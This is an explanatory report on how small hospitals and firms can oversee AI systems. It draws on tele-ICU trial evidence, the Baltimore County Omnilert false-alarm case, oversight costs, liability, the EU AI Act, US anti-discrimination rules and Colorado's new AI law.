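Early studies of remote support for intensive care reported large benefits. *A multicenter study of ICU telemedicine reengineering of adult critical care*, by Lilly, McLaughlin and colleagues, examined 118,990 patients in 56 intensive care units. Deaths in intensive care fell by about 20% and deaths in hospital by about 15%, according to the review *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals*. *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU*, a Japanese study of 26,684 patients, also found fewer deaths and complications,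 and lower costs, after remote support began.

But the virtual hospitals review also describes a study of more than 500 American hospitals in which deaths fell by a statistically significant amount at only a minority of those that adopted remote care. All these studies are weakened by the fact that hospitals chose whether and when to adopt remote care. A hospital that buys remote support may be improving its care in other ways at the same time, and comparing patients before and after the purchase would attribute all of the improvement to the remote doctors.

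A randomised trial in Brazil, TELESCOPE, avoided this problem. Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues, who published it in *JAMA* in 2024, assigned 30 general intensive care units in public hospitals either to continue as usual or to get remote support. The units had doctors and nurses on site but no structured daily rounds led by an intensive care specialist, which made them a good test of outside expertise. On weekdays, a remote specialist led a round by video with a nurse and a respiratory therapist. The remote team also held monthly meetings about each unit's performance and supplied 19 treatment protocols.

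The table gives the main results for 15,230 patients, as summarised by Critical Care Reviews.

| Outcome | Remote support | Usual care | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average stay in intensive care | 8.1 days | 7.1 days | 8.2% longer (5.4% shorter to 23.8% longer) |
| Died in hospital | 41.6% | 40.2% | 7% lower odds (22% lower to 12% higher) |

The trial found no benefit, and its evidence on length of stay is fairly strong. The researchers had hoped to shorten stays by a day and a half, or almost 20%, but the confidence interval makes even a 6% reduction unlikely. The result for deaths is less certain, because the interval includes a worthwhile reduction.

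Other trials don't change this conclusion much. *Telemedicine in adult intensive care* (Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies, of which only three were randomised. Two of the three found no evidence of a difference in intensive care deaths and one favoured usual care, but the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Of the 23 non-randomised studies, 18 compared patients before and after the hospital introduced remote care.

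### Why good advice may not change outcomes

The remote specialists made 151,723 recommendations, or almost five per patient at each visit, and local staff in Brazil accepted 74% of them. The explanation is therefore probably what happened after staff accepted the advice, or the limits of what the advice could achieve.

The local team may have lacked the means to act. A doctor can agree that a patient is ready to leave intensive care, but the patient will stay if no other ward has a free bed. Critical Care Reviews suggests this as a possible reason, along with the remote team's purely advisory role and visits taking place on only 68% of eligible days. Almost three-quarters of the patients arrived after the COVID-19 pandemic began, when hospitals were under unusual strain.

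The remote team's authority may matter too. Kalvelage, Rademacher and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making Authority During Tele-ICU Care Reduces Mortality and Length of Stay*, concluded from a meta-analysis that remote care worked when the remote team could make decisions. But most research on remote intensive care isn't randomised, and hospitals willing to hand over authority may also cooperate better in other ways.

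In *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, TELESCOPE investigators dos Santos, Chaves and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation: the programme may have focused too much on the specialist doctor and too little on the rest of the team and how the unit was run. Their second trial, in 25 Brazilian units, adds remote nursing, physiotherapy and pharmacy support and a package for managing quality and safety. The plan, published in October 2026, gives no results. It also describes a German trial, ERIC, in which remote support led staff to follow recommended care more often but didn't directly improve patients' outcomes.

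An AI hub could easily have the same problem. Suppose it tells a hospital that its sepsis threshold is too low, and the chief nurse agrees. If a larger institution controls the record system, as at Grande Ronde Hospital, the threshold may stay the same for months. A hub that counted accepted recommendations would record this as a success, so it should instead count the changes hospitals make and measure how long they take.

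The comparison with intensive care is probably too pessimistic in one respect. A remote specialist can shorten stays only by influencing hundreds of decisions made by many people, but dealing with an AI fault may take only one decision, such as switching off a model or reversing an update. A site could agree in advance that the hub may do this itself if nobody answers the phone within an hour, provided the ward has another way to detect sepsis.

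### A cancelled alert that still brought armed police

In Baltimore County, Maryland, remote reviewers dismissed a false alarm, but police came anyway. The county's public schools use Omnilert, software that scans images from more than 7,000 school cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025 it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was outside Kenwood High School with a bag of Doritos.

Omnilert told BBC News, in *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*, that its own review team had verified the image as an apparent firearm and passed it to the school district within seconds. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed:

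| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

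Officers pointed guns at Allen and handcuffed him before learning he was unarmed. The police department said the principal had missed the message that reviewers had found no threat. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, four students filed a lawsuit in November 2026 alleging that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active.

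The district's reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes. The weakness was that the principal had received it too. Baltimore County Public Schools says it sends alerts and cancellations to other staff "for awareness purposes". The alert gave the principal enough information to start a police response by phone, and cancelling it in Omnilert could not stop the call. The company said its system had "operated as designed", which may be true of the software but does not help the students.

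The district promised reminders in its annual safety training and told administrators to contact its safety director if they had concerns. The police agreed to remind school officers about procedures after hours. These measures still rely on a frightened person remembering a rule. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes a more reliable safeguard, in which cancellations would appear automatically in the police dispatch system and dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending officers. The district could also delay the principal's copy until the review was finished, but in a real attack people could die during those two minutes.

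The students allege in their lawsuit that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The district says staff need to follow the protocols it already has. Either way, the principal didn't act on the cancellation in the 11 minutes after it was made.

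Baltimore County is a large district with its own safety department, which caught an error that the vendor's reviewers had missed. A district with two schools would probably have no such department. If it relied on the vendor's reviewers, as a small organisation might well, nobody would have cancelled the alert.

A hospital and its hub should therefore agree who can act on an alarm while the hub is still reviewing it, and how everyone who saw the alarm will learn the outcome. Otherwise a nurse could switch off a working sepsis model because of an alarm that the hub had already dismissed.

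### What shared help costs and who pays

Remote intensive care is expensive. *Clinical and Economic Outcomes of Telemedicine Programs in the Intensive Care Unit* (2017), a meta-analysis, put the cost at roughly $50,000 to $100,000 per bed in the first year, or $500,000 to $1 million for a ten-bed unit. Estimates of the effect on hospital costs ranged from a saving of $2,600 per patient to an increase of $5,600. Brazil's health ministry funded the TELESCOPE trial, according to ISGlobal, a research institute that took part.

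The Baltimore Banner reports that the Baltimore County school district's contract with Omnilert costs $2.6 million over three years. That is about $124 per camera per year, not counting the salaries of the district staff who review the alerts. The Kansas template is free online because the nonprofit arm of the state's hospital association paid for its development.

AI oversight should cost much less than remote intensive care, because nobody has to watch patients or install cameras at the bedside. As a hypothetical example, a hub with two analysts, a part-time doctor and the necessary software might cost $600,000 a year, or $15,000 for each of 40 hospitals. If ten hospitals left to save money, the other 30 would each have to pay $20,000, and the hub would have fewer cases to pool. A state or a hospital association could prevent this by paying the hub's fixed costs.

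## Who is legally responsible when oversight is handed to a tool

A small hospital can pay a vendor or a shared service to monitor its sepsis model, but the hospital usually remains responsible. Similarly, a shopkeeper who hires an accountant to fill in a tax return still owes the tax and usually has to pay the penalty if the return is wrong. Whether the shopkeeper can recover the penalty from the accountant depends on their contract and on who made the mistake.

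AI oversight raises two legal questions: who must answer to the patient or regulator, and who ends up paying. Suppose a hospital relies on a faulty model and misses a case of sepsis, and a court orders it to pay the patient $500,000. If the hospital pays the model's vendor $30,000 a year and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, the hospital may recover only 6% of the award. It may get nothing from the maker of the monitoring tool, which probably never promised to catch every fault.

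Laws on discrimination, privacy and professional duties already apply to hospitals that use AI, according to Alaap Shah, a health lawyer interviewed for PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026). Shah argued that hospitals should govern their own AI because "defensibility matters". A monitoring tool can help a hospital defend itself, since a record of regular checks is evidence of reasonable care. But if a technician closed an alert without investigating, the patient's lawyer will have a dated record that the hospital ignored a warning.

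### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no minimum size in that definition, so a clinic with three employees that uses an AI system at work counts as a deployer.

The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems and divide oversight between the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override it and stop it. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator, explains that providers build the oversight tools and deployers assign competent, trained people to use them.

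These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, school admissions and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A sepsis model would probably belong to the second group. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

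The table compares the main duties in Article 26 with what a typical monitoring product can do.

| Deployer's duty | What a purchased monitor can do | What still needs a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the provider's instructions | Flag some uses that break them | Reading them and training staff |
| Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | Nothing | All of it |
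| Keep input data relevant and representative, where the deployer controls them | Test for drift | Finding and fixing the cause |
| Monitor how the system operates | Most routine checks | Judging whether a signal matters |
| Warn the provider and the authorities, and suspend use, if the system may pose a risk | Send a message or switch the system off | Judging the risk and arranging an alternative |
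| Keep logs for at least six months | Nearly all of it | Checking that logging still works |

*Article 26*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons" who have the "necessary competence, training and authority". A deployer that relied on a purchased monitor and an untrained employee would therefore not comply, because the monitor is software and the employee lacks the training. The monitor would help with several other duties, but not with this one.

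The person may not have to be an employee, though. The same article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so a small hospital could probably appoint an analyst at a shared service. That analyst would need the authority to stop the model, which would be hard to arrange at a hospital that doesn't control its own record system. The Act also doesn't specify how much training is enough. A two-hour course might be enough for a tool that sorts job applications by date of arrival, if such a tool counted as high-risk at all, but it would do little to prepare someone to oversee a sepsis model.

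Many small hospitals may not face these duties even in August 2028. The Act exempts systems on the market before the rules apply, until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a later deadline. The Omnibus clarifies that the exemption depends on when the provider sold the first unit of that model. If a provider first sold a sepsis model in 2027, a hospital could therefore buy the same design in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26.

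### What the EU changed for small firms

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies to every deployer and covers all AI systems, including a clinic's note-drafting software. Until July 2026, deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they have to take measures "to support the development" of it, and they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Parliament and Council justified the change partly by citing the old rule's burden on smaller enterprises.

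A small employer such as a clinic could arguably meet the new literacy duty with a short course and some written guidance. But someone who oversees a high-risk system will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires, which the course may not provide.

Most of the Omnibus's other relief for small firms goes to those that develop AI rather than those that deploy it. Small developers can submit simpler technical documentation and run a simpler quality management system. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, must assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's rights. The EU's AI Office has to develop a questionnaire for this, including an automated tool. The tool could help deployers complete the questionnaire, but they would still be responsible for the answers.

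Small firms also face lower limits on fines. A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. A firm with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000.

By August 2027, the European Commission must also specify which requirements to relax for products such as medical devices, where other EU laws protect people equally well. It can relax Article 14 but not Article 26. Manufacturers may therefore have lighter duties under the AI Act, while the hospitals that buy from them keep all of theirs.

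The Act deals less well with AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's oversight rules don't suit systems designed to work largely without people, and that agents make it harder for deployers to get the information they need from developers. Many agents also aren't high-risk under the Act, so a small firm's agent that pays invoices could fall outside Article 26.

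### American rules for hospitals

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. The federal rule that applies most directly to a hospital's AI is a ban on discrimination in section 92.210 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines a "patient care decision support tool" as anything, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, this definition includes paper flowcharts for triage.

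*45 CFR 92.210* (2024), as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. Hospitals have had to comply since 1 May 2025.

The rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, and section 92.210 isn't one of them.

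Small hospitals are not exempt, but the standard is flexible. When the Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule, it said it might consider a provider's size and resources, and would expect more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice. It might also consider whether the developer had given the provider information about the tool, and whether the provider had a process for evaluating tools.

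Suppose a small hospital learns that its sepsis model uses age, but has too few very old patients to test the model on them properly. A reasonable effort would probably be to ask the vendor for results by age group, keep the answer, and tell nurses if the model is weaker for the oldest patients. This would take a few hours and wouldn't require a statistician. But the rule concerns only discrimination, so most of oversight would be left out. The hospital wouldn't break the rule by using a model that missed half of all septic patients, regardless of age, sex or race.

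The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI asked for much more in their September 2025 guidance, including local validation and continuous monitoring. The guidance is voluntary, and the two bodies said practical playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. The August 2026 Kansas template is closer to what a small hospital could use.

The main objection is that the guidance may be aspirational for many hospitals. Legal scholars from Harvard and Boston University raised it in *JAMA* in December 2025, as OR Manager's *Considerations for responsible AI use and regulation* (2025) reports. A community hospital is more likely to buy an off-the-shelf product and trust the vendor's assurances than to audit it for bias, which could increase its risk of liability. Although the guidance isn't law, a patient's lawyer could argue that it describes what a careful hospital does.

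The scholars also pointed out that a hospital doesn't have to assess each doctor's competence from scratch, because state licensing agencies have already done so. No such agency exists for AI. A licence for sepsis models would save hundreds of hospitals from repeating the same tests, though it would have to cover a particular version of the model and wouldn't replace local checks.

### Colorado's new law

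Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, run a risk management programme and carry out annual impact assessments, but it exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the most demanding duties. The governor signed a narrower law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law has no exemption for small businesses, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out, but its duties are much lighter.

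Suppose a property manager with eight employees uses software that scores rental applicants. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the firm must tell applicants that it uses the software. If the score contributes to a rejection, the firm has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a "meaningful human review".

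The definition of that review is unusually demanding. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, must look at the original evidence, and must not "default to the system output". It isn't enough for an employee to look at the score and confirm it. However, the firm only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a very small firm may argue that it can't afford one.

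Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a problem before taking action. That is long enough to train a reviewer, so an honest small firm has little reason to fear a ruinous fine.

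If the software leads to illegal discrimination, the law also requires the court to divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. If the damages were $100,000 and the court found the developer 70% at fault, the property manager would have to pay $30,000. A contract that made the property manager cover the developer's share would be void, which matters because small customers can rarely negotiate such clauses away. But if the property manager had used the software for something the developer never intended, such as choosing which employees to dismiss, the developer would generally not be liable.

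This protection covers only discrimination. A vendor can still use a contract to limit its liability to a hospital for a missed case of sepsis. The law may also not cover the maker of a separate monitor, because it applies to technology that influences decisions about people, and a monitor may only check a system that does.

Most of the law's other duties don't apply to hospitals or clinics in Colorado, except when they use AI in employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and explain any use of AI in deciding who qualifies for financial help.

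### Whether a duty to oversee does any good

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that laws requiring human oversight may make matters worse. It examines 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement.

Green argued that people can't do what oversight policies require. They tend to defer to algorithms, and when they overrule one, they often make the decision worse. Requiring oversight therefore makes a flawed system look safe enough to use, because a person is supposedly checking it. It also lets the agency that chose the system and the company that built it blame that person when the system fails.

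The argument is especially worrying for small organisations. To comply with Article 26, a hospital might name its only IT technician as overseer of the sepsis model and send them on a short course. The board could then approve a model it might otherwise have rejected. If the model began to miss patients with sepsis, the technician would probably not notice, and the hospital's records would name the technician as the person responsible for oversight.

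Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

Defenders of these duties can reply that nobody pays for training or better tools until they have to. Hospitals may skip local evaluation partly because they believe nobody requires it. A legal duty would give a quality officer a reason to ask for time and money, and give vendors a reason to build products that people can oversee. There is some evidence of this effect in research, where Gaube and colleagues describe their framework for effective oversight as partly a response to laws such as Article 14.

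Liability rules can also create demand for oversight without specifying how to carry it out. Colorado dropped its requirement for impact assessments, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new liability rules may lead companies to carry out such measures anyway. A company that has to pay for its share of the fault has a reason to reduce that share.

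For small deployers, the reply is convincing only if they can buy what the duty requires. Two hundred hospitals needing a trained overseer could support a shared service, and the duty might help create one. But if no such service exists by 2028, most will name a technician as overseer and file a certificate. Training alone is also a weak answer to Green, since 20 hours of it didn't stop physicians from following ChatGPT's mistakes. A duty to give someone authority is more promising, because a small hospital can let its chief nurse switch off a model at almost no cost.

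Regulators could test oversight cheaply by adapting Green's proposal. A shared service could show the overseer dashboards and charts from ten past months, with faults planted in three of the months, and ask which three were faulty. Someone guessing would pick the right three once in 120 attempts on average. If the overseer failed, the hospital would learn before a patient was harmed that the overseer needed more help or a different job.

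### Exempting small deployers or moving the duty

If small deployers can't do the job, lawmakers could exempt them, make developers do it, or forbid them to use systems they can't oversee.

Colorado's approach of lighter duties for everyone seems better than exempting small organisations, because even a firm with eight employees can tell people that it uses AI and let them challenge the result. An exemption would spare small organisations from paperwork that protects nobody, but patients at a small hospital face the same risks as patients elsewhere, and often have no other hospital nearby. It would also make small hospitals an attractive market for products that larger customers had tested and rejected.

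Moving duties to developers makes most sense when a developer can do the work once for every customer. In Colorado, developers will have to tell deployers about known limitations and important updates, and explain how to monitor the system and review its decisions. Notice of updates is the contract term a small organisation most needs, and the property manager will now get it without negotiating. A hospital usually won't, because the healthcare exemption also covers companies that provide services to hospitals.

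Product liability law can also shift more of the cost to developers. A revised EU directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. A patient could claim directly against the maker of a faulty sepsis model, and perhaps against the maker of a faulty monitor. The patient would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury.

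Developers can't do everything, because they don't know about local changes, such as a laboratory replacing its analyser. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that turns a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system takes on the duties of a provider. A small employer could do this by asking an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants. The original developer would then have to share documentation and help with compliance, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Developers can specify this in one sentence of their terms of use, so a small firm should read those terms before using a chatbot for hiring.

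The AI Act also comes close to banning uses that a deployer can't oversee. Once Article 26 applies, a small hospital can lawfully use a sepsis model only if it finds a competent person with authority over the model. This is a better rule than a ban based on size, since the hospital can meet it by sharing an expert. People could still die if a hospital had to switch off a useful model because it had no qualified overseer. Regulators could reduce that risk by helping to pay for shared overseers before August 2028.
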